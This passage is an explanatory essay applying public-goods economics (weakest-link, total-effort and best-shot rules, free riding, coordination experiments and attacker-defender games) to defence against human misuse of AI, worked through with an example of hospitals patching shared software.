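# When AI misuse defense is a weakest-link problem and when it is not

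## What do weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot mean?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A criminal might have a model write code to break into a hospital's computers, or a propagandist might have one write thousands of fake comments. Many parties can make such harm less likely or less severe. The model's developer can add safeguards, which stop or detect harmful use. The maintainer of the hospital's software can issue a patch that fixes a security flaw, and the hospital can install it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer could argue that its safeguards suffice, distinguishes safeguards from measures taken elsewhere. Safeguards make the model harder to misuse, while measures elsewhere, such as hardening critical infrastructure, make attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging. A defender is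 any party that does either.

Much of what defenders produce is a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something open to everyone that one party can use without leaving less for the rest. Standard examples are fire protection, national defence and climate mitigation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Goods*). Public goods invite free riding, which means doing less because others' efforts protect you too. Blomquist and colleagues expect free riding in AI safety generally, because a company pays the full cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit.

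How much damage a free rider does depends on the aggregation rule, which determines how the defenders' separate efforts combine into one level of protection. This rule can take very different forms.

### The three rules

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the efforts of n defenders and F for the protection they all share. Then:

- weakest link: F = min(x₁, …, xₙ), the smallest effort any defender makes
- total effort: F = x₁ + … + xₙ, the sum of the efforts
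- best shot: F = max(x₁, …, xₙ), the largest effort any defender makes

Economists long treated the sum of everyone's efforts (total-effort) as the standard case. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer added the minimum (weakest-link) and the maximum (best-shot). His example for the minimum was a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds the dike along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point and floods everybody, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. For the maximum, Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give the example of research, where the greatest effort achieves a breakthrough that everyone can use. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) points out that one successful asteroid interception likewise protects the whole planet, whereas cutting greenhouse gases takes the summed effort of many countries.

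Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with city walls. Under total effort, a single wall's strength depends on the combined work of its builders. Under weakest link, the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as the lowest point. Under best shot, the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters. The same builders, working equally hard, could fall under any of the three rules. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* uses fighters instead. If each family guards its own stretch of wall in a siege, the city depends on the laziest and most cowardly family (weakest link). If champions settle the war by single combat, it depends on the most valiant knight (best shot). In a war of attrition, everyone's efforts add up (total effort).

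Varian also separates F, which determines whose effort counts, from P(F), the probability that the system holds at that level of F. Varian assumes that P rises with F but flattens out, so doubling F may fall far short of doubling that probability.

Economists usually call the aggregation rule a "social composition function" or an "aggregation technology". Sandler (2006) describes its uses in the study of alliances, counterterrorism and weapon proliferation. In *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994) devised a statistical test to distinguish best-shot from weakest-link cases and applied it to four alliances, including the Warsaw Pact. In computer security, *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adopted all three rules and added a "weakest target" game.

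The island is a flawed example because a nervous landowner on Anarchia could build a dike around their whole plot, including the inland border. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* considers a square island split between two owners. An owner who relies on the neighbor builds along two side-lengths of coast. An owner who also walls off the inland border builds along three, which costs 50% more for each unit of height, but stays dry whatever the neighbor does. So the weakest defense determines everyone's protection only where defenders can't wall themselves off from one another, or where doing so costs too much. The same applies to computer networks. A hospital shares a careless supplier's weakness if the two are permanently connected, but if the hospital can cut the connection, it can avoid that weakness at some expense.

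### The cases in between

Pure minimums and pure maximums are rare. Arce and Sandler think most problems between countries fit milder versions, which they call weaker-link and better-shot. Under a weaker-link rule, the smallest effort affects the result most, followed by the second smallest, and so on. A better-shot rule reverses this order.

Arce and Sandler give numerical examples with two countries, where one contributes one unit and the other contributes nothing. In the weaker-link example, each country then gets a benefit of 2 before costs. Another unit raises that benefit to 3 if it comes from the country already contributing, and to 4 if it comes from the other. In the better-shot example, each country starts with a benefit of 4, and another unit raises it to 7 if it comes from the country already contributing, but only to 6 if it comes from the other. Arce and Sandler classify virus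 precautions by a network's users as weaker-link. Their better-shot examples include the polio vaccines, because having both the Salk and the Sabin vaccine was worth more than having only the better one.

A single formula covers the whole range. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, study a function that raises each effort to a power, adds the results with weights, and then undoes the power. With equal weights of 1/n it becomes the generalized mean:

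F = ((x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r) / n)^(1/r)

The exponent r sets how much the low efforts count against the high ones. At r = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. Below 1 the low efforts weigh more heavily, and as r falls toward minus infinity F approaches the minimum. Above 1 the high efforts gain weight, and as r grows toward plus infinity F approaches the maximum. Three defenders with efforts of 1, 4 and 16 show how it moves:

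| r | F for efforts 1, 4 and 16 |
|---|---|
| toward minus infinity | 1 (weakest link) |
| −10 | 1.1 |
| −1 | 2.3 |
| toward 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 (average) |
| 2 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 14.3 |
| toward plus infinity | 16 (best shot) |

The average is the total divided by the number of defenders, so for a fixed group it stands in for total effort. It misleads when the group changes size, because a newcomer who makes a below-average effort raises the total but lowers the average. When r is negative, everyone's effort affects F as long as every defender makes some effort, but F falls to zero if even one makes none. A defense against misuse can therefore look like a joint effort in ordinary times and still collapse when a single party stops contributing.

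In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) uses a different scale that is perhaps easier to picture. He orders the efforts from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. This gives the sum of the efforts if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest effort has weight 1 and the others 0. Weights of 1, ½ and 0 on efforts of 1, 4 and 16 give 3, a weaker-link result in which the top defender's effort has no effect.

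### How the attacker's path produces the rule

Which rule applies depends heavily on the path the attacker has to take. Suppose five defenders each independently stop an attacker half the time.

Suppose five defenders each have an independent 50% chance of stopping an attacker. If they guard alternative routes, any one of which is enough for the attacker, then an attacker who tries all five fails only when all five defenders succeed. The chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3%, so the attacker gets in about 97% of the time. If the same defenders, with the same effort and skill, are instead arranged as barriers in series, the attacker must beat all five and gets in only about 3% of the time.

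Barriers in series are exactly a total-effort problem when effort is measured on a logarithmic scale. The attacker's chances of getting past each barrier multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A defender's effort can therefore be measured by how many times it halves the attacker's chance of success. Five barriers that each stop half of all attempts contribute five halvings, which leaves the attacker a 1 in 32 chance. A sixth halving lowers it to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, no matter which defender supplies it.

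Alternative routes behave differently under the same measure. If four of the five defenders improve to five halvings each, so that each stops about 97% of attempts, while the fifth stays at one, the network holds 44% of the time. It can never hold more than half the time, however much the four improve, because the fifth route alone lets in half the attempts. If the fifth defender also reaches five halvings, the network holds 85% of the time. Independent routes thus give a weaker-link rule, in which the least guarded route limits how often the network can hold.

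Security equals exactly the minimum defense across routes when the same level of skill decides the outcome on every route. An attacker who can beat any defense below a certain standard gets in if and only if at least one route falls below it, so only the lowest defense matters. If the same attacker must instead pass several barriers in series, the rule becomes best shot. The easier barriers add nothing, because anyone who can pass the hardest one can pass the others too.

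Whether barriers fail independently therefore matters a great deal. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give figures for alignment techniques, which are methods of keeping AI systems themselves from causing harm, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse. If ten layers of protection each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail under the same conditions, they all fail together one time in ten, and nine of the layers add no protection. Engineers often picture such layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up, as they do when the same trick defeats every safeguard.

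These calculations assume an attacker who tries every route. An attacker with a limited budget has to choose where to strike while the defender chooses what to guard, which makes the problem a game. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys games of this kind. Attackers' efforts can also combine by a rule. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a group of attackers under best shot against a group of defenders under weakest link, so the attackers' strongest effort is set against the defenders' weakest.

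### A test for telling the rules apart

To tell which rule holds, one must first specify the harm, the defenders and the effort, and the harm takes the most care to specify. For example, if the harm is the theft of a patient database that five hospitals can all open, one careless hospital exposes everybody's records, and the problem is close to weakest link. If each hospital runs its own separate system and the harm is the number of hospitals that have to turn patients away, each hospital's precautions reduce the total, so the efforts add up. If the harm is the closure of one particular hospital with its own system, the outcome depends on that hospital's effort, and hardly any public good is involved. The effort should also be measurable, such as the number of days a hospital takes to install a patch. Money spent is a poor measure because a defender can spend a lot on the wrong thing.

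Then come three questions. What happens to protection if one defender stops? What if one doubles its effort? And what if all of them raise their efforts together? With the efforts 1, 4 and 16 again, the rules give these levels of F:

| Change | Weakest link | Total effort | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 21 | 16 |
| The middle defender stops | 0 | 17 | 16 |
| The lowest defender doubles | 2 | 22 | 16 |
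| The middle defender doubles | 1 | 25 | 16 |
| The highest defender doubles | 1 | 37 | 32 |
| All three double | 2 | 42 | 32 |

The effect of a change in effort can depend on which defender makes it. Doubling the highest effort does nothing under weakest link, and doubling the lowest does nothing under best shot. The differences are clearest when all defenders start with equal effort. Under weakest link, any one of them can then ruin the protection, but none can improve it alone. Under best shot, any one can improve it, but none can ruin it alone. Under total effort, each can raise or lower it slightly.

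Under every rule, it helps if all the defenders increase their effort together, so the third question is mainly useful for checking whether the list of defenders is complete. If they could all double their efforts without making the harm less likely, the attacker probably has a way around them, and the list is missing someone.

Different rules can apply at different stages of the same threat. Varian notes that many systems mix the rules, and Anderson and Moore find a mix within a single software company. Writing a program can depend on the most careless programmer, who introduces the flaw, while testing it can depend on the sum of everyone's work. They conclude that companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers.

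Defense against an AI-assisted attack on software that many hospitals run divides in much the same way. Searching for flaws before the attackers find them is closer to total effort, because each searcher may catch something the others missed. Writing the patch is best shot, because one good patch serves every hospital. Installing it is weakest link wherever the hospitals share a network that an intruder can enter through any of them. A second patch would not protect those hospitals if one of them had not installed the first.

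## How much free riding does each structure produce?

Varian uses a small model to work out how far free riding holds effort back under each aggregation rule. Each defender values the system's survival at v and pays c for every unit of effort x. The system holds with probability P(F), so a defender's expected payoff is

v P(F) − c x

The group's payoff is the sum of the defenders' payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, each defender chooses its own effort, and none could do better by changing its effort alone. At the optimum, the defenders' efforts maximize the group's payoff. The difference in group payoff between the optimum and the equilibrium is the loss from defenders choosing their efforts separately.

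Suppose the defenders are ten hospitals, each with v = 10 and c = 1, and let P = 1 − e^(−F). Each additional 0.69 units of F halves the chance of failure, so the total-effort case here describes barriers in series.

### Total effort

A hospital keeps adding effort as long as the next bit is worth more than it costs. A little more effort raises P at the rate P′(F), which is worth v P′(F) to the hospital, so it stops where

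v P′(F) = c

If P = 1 − e^(−F), the slope P′(F) is e^(−F) and the stopping point is F = ln(v/c). For v = 10 and c = 1, F = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and P = 0.90.

The condition fixes the total but not who provides it. A hospital that wants a total of 2.30 and sees the others providing 2 adds 0.30. If the others already provide 2.30, it adds nothing. With ten identical hospitals, any split of 2.30 is therefore an equilibrium, from ten equal shares of 0.23 to one hospital providing all of it.

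A unit of effort is worth ten times as much to the group as to a single hospital, because it protects all ten. The group's optimum is where 100 P′(F) = 1, so F = ln 100 = 4.61 and P = 0.99. When the hospitals act separately, their total effort is half that amount, and attacks succeed ten times as often. The group's payoff falls by only about 7%, from 94.4 to 87.7, because the first units of effort stop most attacks.

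The free riding becomes extreme once the hospitals differ. Suppose one of them has v = 12. It wants a total of ln 12, or 2.48, while the other nine want only 2.30. Once its effort pushes the total past 2.30, each of the others does better by cutting back. In the only equilibrium, that hospital provides all 2.48 and the other nine provide nothing. In general, the defender with the highest ratio of v to c provides all the effort, and everyone else free rides.

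The defender who does all the work may not be the one who can do it at the lowest cost. Suppose a software maintainer can produce a unit of effort at a cost of 0.5 and values protection at 2, so its ratio of value to cost is 4. A hospital has a cost of 1 per unit and values protection at 10, so its ratio is 10. The hospital then does everything at twice the maintainer's cost, although it would be optimal for the maintainer to do it all. An AI developer that could block some kind of attack at low cost, but loses little when the attack succeeds, is in the same position as the maintainer.

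### Best shot

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, and with these linear costs the total effort provided is the same in both. One hospital provides 2.30 where 4.61 would be best, so P is 0.90 instead of 0.99. Under best shot, however, splitting the work wastes half the effort, because two hospitals that each provide 1.15 get protection of only 1.15.

The equivalence between total effort and best shot does not extend to who contributes. In Varian's analysis, the defender with the highest ratio does the work under both rules. Under total effort this must be so, because that defender can add to what others provide. If another hospital supplies 2.30, the one with v = 12 adds the missing 0.18. Under best shot it can't build on the other hospital's effort, so to improve on 2.30 it has to produce the full 2.48 itself.

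The keener hospital does better by relying on the other hospital, for a payoff of 12 × 0.90 = 10.8, than by taking over, for a payoff of 12 × 0.917 − 2.48, or about 8.5. So it free rides, and a less keen hospital ends up as the sole contributor. With the other nine at v = 10, the keenest hospital is sure to take over only if its own v exceeds about 49. Below that, any of the ten could be the sole contributor, and the level of protection depends on which one it is. For example, if the keenest has v = 40, P is 0.975 when it contributes and 0.90 when one of the others does.

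Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, notes that when groups compete for a prize under best shot, a weaker player can be the group's only contributor unless the strong player values the prize sufficiently more than the weaker player does.

### When each unit of effort costs more than the last

The other important simplification is that costs are linear. Security teams usually look for the easy flaws first, and each further flaw takes longer to find. Suppose instead that effort x costs x²/2, so that the cost of a little more effort is proportional to x. The first bit of effort then costs almost nothing, so every hospital contributes something when security depends on total effort.

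Each of the ten identical hospitals now stops adding effort where 10 e^(−F) = x. Each provides 0.34, for a total of 3.39 and P = 0.97. The optimum is 0.52 each, with P = 0.995. Total effort is still too low, but every hospital contributes. If the hospitals differ, each contributes in proportion to what protection is worth to it, so one with v = 2 does a fifth as much as one with v = 10.

Best shot gains nothing from spreading the work, because ten equally small efforts are worth no more than one of them. A single hospital provides 1.75, which gives P = 0.83, while the optimum is for a single hospital to provide 3.39, which gives P = 0.97. These levels aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because small efforts are now easier and large ones harder. The two rules can still be compared with each other, and their results now differ because spreading the work helps when effort gets harder as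 it goes on, and only total effort allows it.

### Weakest link

Under weakest link, a hospital's payoff is v P(min) − c x, where min is the lowest effort in the group. Suppose nine hospitals each provide 1. If the tenth provides 1.1, its payoff falls by 0.1 because the minimum is still 1. If it provides 0.9, it saves 0.1 but loses about 0.39 in protection, because it lowers the minimum to 0.9. So it also provides 1.

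The same reasoning holds at every level up to 2.30. Above that, a hospital would save more than it loses by reducing its effort slightly. Up to that level, each hospital matches the lowest effort among the others, so every equal level from 0 to 2.30 is an equilibrium. Zero is an equilibrium because a hospital that defends the network alone wastes its money.

Nobody can free ride here in the strict sense, because a hospital that does less lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. This also aligns private and common interests. If all ten hospitals raise their effort together, the total gain and total cost are both ten times one hospital's. The factor of ten cancels, so the optimum is 2.30 each, which is also the best equilibrium.

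At the weakest-link optimum, ten hospitals put in 23 units of effort between them to reach P = 0.90, whereas 2.30 units are enough under total effort. This is why Varian finds that a weakest-link system should be less reliable than a total-effort one, even at its optimum.

If one of the ten is instead a small clinic with v = 2, it stops at ln 2, or 0.69, and the others have no reason to go higher. The best equilibrium falls to 0.69 each, with P = 0.50. Protection is worth 92 to the group, and each unit by which all ten raise their effort lowers its payoff by 10, so at the optimum e^(−x) = 10/92, which gives 2.22 each and P = 0.89. One reluctant defender out of ten therefore holds the group's payoff to 39.1 in the best equilibrium, about a third below the 59.8 it would get at the optimum.

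The clinic has good reason to stay at 0.69, where its payoff is 0.31. At the optimum its payoff would be −0.44, so it would do better to give up protection altogether than to meet the standard that suits the others. Each of the other nine would gain about 2.4 from moving to the optimum, so a subsidy to the clinic can pay for itself.

Under total effort, the same clinic makes almost no difference. The other hospitals still provide 2.30, and P stays at 0.90. The table gives P for both versions of the example, with linear costs.

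| Rule | Ten equal hospitals, deciding separately | Optimum | One hospital with v = 2, deciding separately | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Best shot | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Weakest link | 0 to 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.89 |

All this assumes that the hospitals know one another's costs and values. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) instead assumes that each player knows only its own cost. If one player's costs then become likely to be lower, every player benefits, because the others can expect it to contribute more. But making the players more alike can leave them worse off. Sharing technology or talking beforehand can raise payoffs a lot, though in some of the paper's examples neither helps.

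### What happens as the group grows

If costs are linear, going from ten identical hospitals to twenty does not change the total-effort equilibrium. Hospitals still stop adding effort once the total reaches 2.30. The optimal total rises from 4.61 to 5.30 because the same effort now protects twice as many hospitals, so the shortfall grows even though no hospital is less safe than before. If marginal costs rise with effort, doubling the number of hospitals increases total effort from 3.39 to 3.93, although each hospital cuts its own effort from 0.34 to 0.20.

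In the weakest-link model, adding identical hospitals changes neither the best equilibrium nor the optimum, so in theory a thousand identical hospitals are as safe as ten.

When defenders differ, as real ones do, larger groups are more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link. Varian derives this result for defenders whose costs differ. Suppose one hospital in twenty has v = 2 and another one in twenty has v = 50. A group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one hospital with v = 2, and a group of fifty has a 92% chance. Under weakest link, one such hospital lowers P from 0.90 to 0.50. The chances of including at least one hospital with v = 50 are the same, and under total effort one such hospital raises P to 0.98.

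Best shot has a further problem in larger groups, because each member may wait for another to go first. Suppose identical hospitals must each decide, without knowing what the others will do, whether to write a patch at an effort of 2.30 or wait. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where all hospitals behave alike, each writes the patch with the probability that makes writing and waiting equally attractive. With two hospitals, each writes it 74% of the time, and nobody writes it 7% of the time. With ten, each writes it only 14% of the time, and nobody writes it 22% of the time. So a flaw that concerns everyone can stay open longer than one that concerns two parties, even though more people could have fixed it.

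### Free riding in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) tested all three rules with human subjects. They noted that people free ride much less than the standard theory predicts, and suggested that this might be partly because efforts don't always simply add up. In theory, free riding should be least under weakest link and greatest under best shot. The results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules when subjects moved in turn, but subjects who chose simultaneously by sealed bid got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

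Varian also shows why moving in turn helps. Under weakest link, the first mover knows that the second will match its effort up to the second's own target. The first mover can therefore safely choose the highest level that both are willing to provide, which eliminates the bad equilibria.

Under total effort, taking turns can make things worse. If the hospital with v = 12 moves first and visibly does nothing, one with v = 10 puts in an effort of 2.30. The first hospital then gets 10.8, compared with 8.5 if it had done the work itself. Varian concludes that the less keen defender should move first, because the keener one will make up the shortfall.

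Sheremeta compared the rules in a contest among 108 students at Purdue University. Two groups of three competed for a prize, and each group's chance of winning was its share of their combined performance. Each group had one strong player, who would get 60 tokens for winning, and two weak players, who would get 30 each. The students played 30 rounds in newly mixed groups. Under the total-effort rule, the strong player was predicted to put in 15 tokens and the weak players nothing.

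Under total effort, about 70% of the weak players' choices were above zero, and groups put in 40.5 on average, nearly three times the prediction. Under best shot, only 28% of the weak players' choices were above zero, and the strong player's effort was the highest in the group about three quarters of the time. Under weakest link, strong players' effort averaged 7.7 and weak players' averaged 7.0, compared with 7.5 in the best equilibrium. Efforts within a group didn't match perfectly, so the group minimum averaged only 4.8.

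As theory predicts, free riding was greatest under best shot and least under weakest link. But players contributed much more under total effort than predicted, and Sheremeta thinks the most likely explanation is that they identified with their group. Defenders who don't see themselves as a team may well contribute less. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, used a two-person total-effort game without rival groups to test the prediction that only one player contributes. In that game, too, contributions were more even than predicted.

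The best-shot rule also produced too much effort when the players were equals. By Sheremeta's account, Harrison and Hirshleifer's subjects put in four times the predicted effort under that rule, probably because it wasn't clear which of them should act. Having a strong player in each group solved this. Groups mostly settled on that player as the obvious sole contributor, although in theory a weak player could have filled the role. For a task like writing a patch, then, it may matter more that everyone agrees whose job it is than who is keenest to do it.

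In a second set of contests in the same experiment, the players in one group valued winning at 90, 15 and 15, and those in the other at 60, 30 and 30, so both groups had a total of 120 at stake. The uneven group won more often under best shot and less often under weakest link. Under total effort, theory gave the uneven group a 60% chance of winning, but the more even group won 59% of the time. A fixed amount of motivation is therefore best concentrated in one defender under best shot and spread out under weakest link. The best division under total effort is less clear, since the theory and the experiment disagree.

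### Do groups reach the best weakest-link outcome?

Varian thinks it is natural to expect defenders to reach the best weakest-link equilibrium, because they all prefer it to the other equilibria. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt trace the same expectation to Hirshleifer, who argued that a group will provide the efficient amount when nobody can free ride. They note that two-player experiments supported this, but larger groups did not behave that way.

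The classic test is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. Each student earned, in dollars,

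0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose an effort of 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the students normally learned only the lowest effort in the group.

The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, which removed any reason to hold back, and 96% of the students reached the highest effort by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84% were at the lowest effort within five rounds.

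Pairs did much better, but only when the same two players stayed together. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) report in *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments, that these pairs reached the efficient outcome, while players who met a new partner each round did not.

Group size matters so much because effort 7 pays off only if everyone else chooses it too. If students can choose only effort 1 or effort 7, then 1 earns $0.70 for certain, while 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else also chooses 7 and $0.10 otherwise. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else does so is at least 50%. A student with one partner needs to be at least 50% sure of that partner, but a student with fourteen others who decide independently needs to be about 95% sure of each. In the larger group, a student who believes that nearly everyone will choose 7 can still be right to choose 1.

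The ten hospitals are in a somewhat easier position because protection is worth more to them relative to its cost. An effort of 2.30 beats doing nothing if the chance that all the others match it is at least 26%. That still requires each of the ten hospitals to be about 86% sure of every other, and with fifty hospitals it requires 97%. So the best equilibrium can fail to appear even when every defender wants it and can afford it. This problem differs from that of the clinic with v = 2, and paying a defender who already wants to take part will solve it only if the others come to expect that defender's effort.

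Devetag and Ortmann argue that economists have made too much of this collapse. Several teams replicated it with groups of 6 to 14, but many changes to the design weaken it. Groups do better when effort costs less or the best outcome pays more. They also tend to raise their effort over time when they play more rounds and can adjust it in smaller steps. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

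Whether that applies to defenders depends on who they are. Two hospitals that share a network for years and can see each other's patching records resemble the fixed pairs, so Varian's expectation seems reasonable for them. Hundreds of organizations that depend on the same software and learn about one another's effort mainly when one of them is hacked look more like the large groups in Texas.

Unlike those students, defenders rarely know how much effort is enough to keep an attacker out. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied this problem in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, an experiment with 580 participants in Vienna. In groups of ten, each person had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Contributing cost €0.10 per token for the first ten and €0.50 for the rest, and each contributed token paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15.

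Under weakest link, each member had to contribute at least the threshold amount. Under total effort, the group's sum had to reach ten times that amount. Some groups knew the threshold was 15 tokens per person. Others knew only that it lay somewhere from 14 to 16, or from 10 to 20, with every whole number equally likely (for total effort, the ranges were 140 to 160 and 100 to 200 for the group). Before contributing, members sent one another non-binding pledges. The groups' average chances of reaching the threshold were:

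| What the group knew about the threshold | Weakest link | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 90% | 60% |
| Narrow range | 46% | 74% |
| Wide range | 15% | 50% |

With a known threshold, weakest link did better than total effort. Under weakest link, there was one obvious amount to contribute, and 99% of participants contributed at least that much. Under total effort, 14% contributed less than their share, presumably because others could make up for it.

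When the range of possible thresholds was wide, the success rate under weakest link fell sharply, although average contributions hardly changed. A few low contributors caused the failures. One in twenty participants contributed nothing, and at that rate about 40% of randomly formed groups of ten will contain at least one such member. In the experiment, four groups in ten were certain to fail because somebody had contributed less than the lowest possible threshold. Under total effort, a quarter of the participants contributed all 20 tokens, which could offset low contributions by others, but large contributions cannot do this under weakest link.

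Standard equilibrium analysis had predicted the opposite. When the range is wide, total-effort groups have no equilibrium in which everyone contributes the same positive amount, because each person has too little influence on the outcome. Weakest-link groups still have such an equilibrium at every contribution level from 10 to 20 tokens. But these eleven equilibria don't help much, because all ten members of a group must pick the same one.

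We can be less sure that total effort is resilient than that weakest link is fragile. In earlier total-effort experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, uncertainty about the threshold cut the success rate from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that pledges may explain the different results. Their own participants largely kept their word, while those in the earlier experiments contributed only about half of what they had pledged. The earlier participants had also played practice rounds, where they may have learned not to trust one another. With only eight to ten groups in each condition in Vienna, chance could easily produce differences as large as those seen under total effort.

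Pledges helped most under weakest link. Only 30% of weakest-link groups reached a known threshold in a first round without pledges, compared with 90% afterward, when they could make pledges. Under total effort, the share rose from 30% to 60%. Pledges helped weakest-link groups much less when participants knew only that the threshold lay within a wide range, raising the share that reached it from 2% to 15%.

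## What changes when the attacker picks the target?

The models so far treat an attack like the sea around Anarchia, which presses equally on every stretch of coast. A human attacker can study the defenses, decide how hard to attack, and choose another target. Varian sketches a simple model with one attacker and one defender. The defender still has effort x, unit cost c and value v. The attacker's effort y costs d per unit, and the attacker gets w if the system fails. Whether the system survives depends on net effort, x − y, so each unit of attack cancels a unit of defense.

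A small extra effort by either side changes the odds by the same amount, so the outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, c/v for the defender or d/w for the attacker. If the defender's ratio is lower, Varian concludes, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to spend to its limit while the attacker keeps attacking. AI uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the other tools available, lowers d, the attacker's cost per unit of effort. This can shift the advantage to the attacker even if the defense stays the same.

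Varian's first conclusion is too favorable to defenders because it considers only small changes in effort. The hospital with v = 10 and c = 1 puts in 2.30 units of effort and holds 90% of the time if nobody attacks. An attacker with w = 5 and d = 1 has twice the hospital's cost-to-value ratio, so by Varian's conclusion it should give up. A small attack is a waste, since it returns about half its cost. But an attack of 2.30 units cancels the whole defense and raises the chance of failure from 10% to 100%, which is worth 4.5 to the attacker and costs 2.30. The hospital's 2.30 units deter only an attacker whose ratio is nearly four times its own or higher. To deter the attacker with w = 5, the hospital has to keep raising its effort until the attacker quits. It can then reduce its effort, which makes attacking worthwhile again.

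Ignoring the attacker's reactions can also make a security budget too small. The Gordon-Loeb model, a standard guide to such budgets, omits the attacker's choices. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) concludes that when the attacker also optimizes, a rational defender should generally invest substantially more than under that model.

### Weakest link and weakest target

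A hospital can also limit the damage from a hack by keeping offline backups, though these don't keep intruders out. This is self-insurance, which, unlike protection, benefits only the party that pays for it.

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, let each defender choose both. An attack comes with probability p and costs the defender L if it succeeds. The defender picks a protection level e and a self-insurance level s, each between 0 and 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs k. With starting wealth M, the defender's payoff is

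M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − b e − k s

where H is the protection it ends up with. Under weakest link, H is the lowest e in the group, so one careless defender exposes everybody. In the weakest-target game, the attacker breaks into whichever defender has the lowest e and leaves the others alone. H is then 0 for the least protected and 1 for everyone else. A spammer who needs some computers to send mail from, and doesn't care whose, behaves like this.

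Suppose ten hospitals each have an expected loss of 10, and that full protection costs 4 and full self-insurance costs 6. In the weakest-link case, a hospital does better to match the lowest level of protection among the others if that level is above two thirds of full protection. Below that, it does better to drop its protection and insure itself. Self-insurance limits a hospital's loss when another hospital is careless, but it also makes dropping protection more attractive. If each of the other hospitals has a 1% chance of doing nothing, full protection is still better in a group of ten, but self-insurance is better once there are 23 or more others. Grossklags and colleagues write that a large group can collapse on the slightest rumor that one member may defect.

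Under total effort, full protection costs a hospital 4 but lowers its own expected loss by only 1, because it raises the group's average protection by a tenth. If the ten hospitals couldn't self-insure, none would protect itself and each would lose 10. Since they can, they all insure at a cost of 6 each, although fully protecting all of them would cost 4 each.

The weakest-target game has no stable level of protection. Each hospital wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected one, which then has a reason to overtake it. If all ten reach full protection, they tie for last place and the attacker breaks into every one of them, so each would do better to drop its protection and insure itself. Once one hospital does that, the others can relax, and the race starts again. The only equilibrium is for hospitals to choose at random. Each of N hospitals skips protection and fully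 insures itself with probability

1 − (k/pL)^(1/(N − 1))

With these costs, that is 40% for two hospitals and about 5.5% for ten. In a larger group, a hospital is more willing to gamble that another hospital will be the weakest.

On average, each hospital does no better than if it had just bought self-insurance, so the ten together lose 60. A planner could cut this to about 6 by leaving one hospital unprotected but fully insured, while the others buy a little protection. Grossklags and colleagues suggest instead using a honeypot, a decoy computer that lures attackers away from real systems.

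They also consider a version in which protection can stop the attack on the weakest target. With the same costs, all ten hospitals then protect themselves fully, for a total of 40, although the sacrifice would still cost only 6. Unlike free riders, defenders here spend too much, because each one pays partly to divert the attack to somebody else. The result depends on the attacker stopping after the easiest victim, which a ransomware gang working through a list of hospitals would not do.

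### When one success is enough

Often a single organization has to guard many entrances, and the attacker needs only one. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) models this as a contest in which both sides place force on each entrance and the larger force wins. Suppose a hospital's network has ten entrances and is worth 100 to the hospital, and a break-in is worth 5 to the attacker. Neither side can be predictable, because the attacker would slightly outbid any fixed defense that cost less than 5 to beat.

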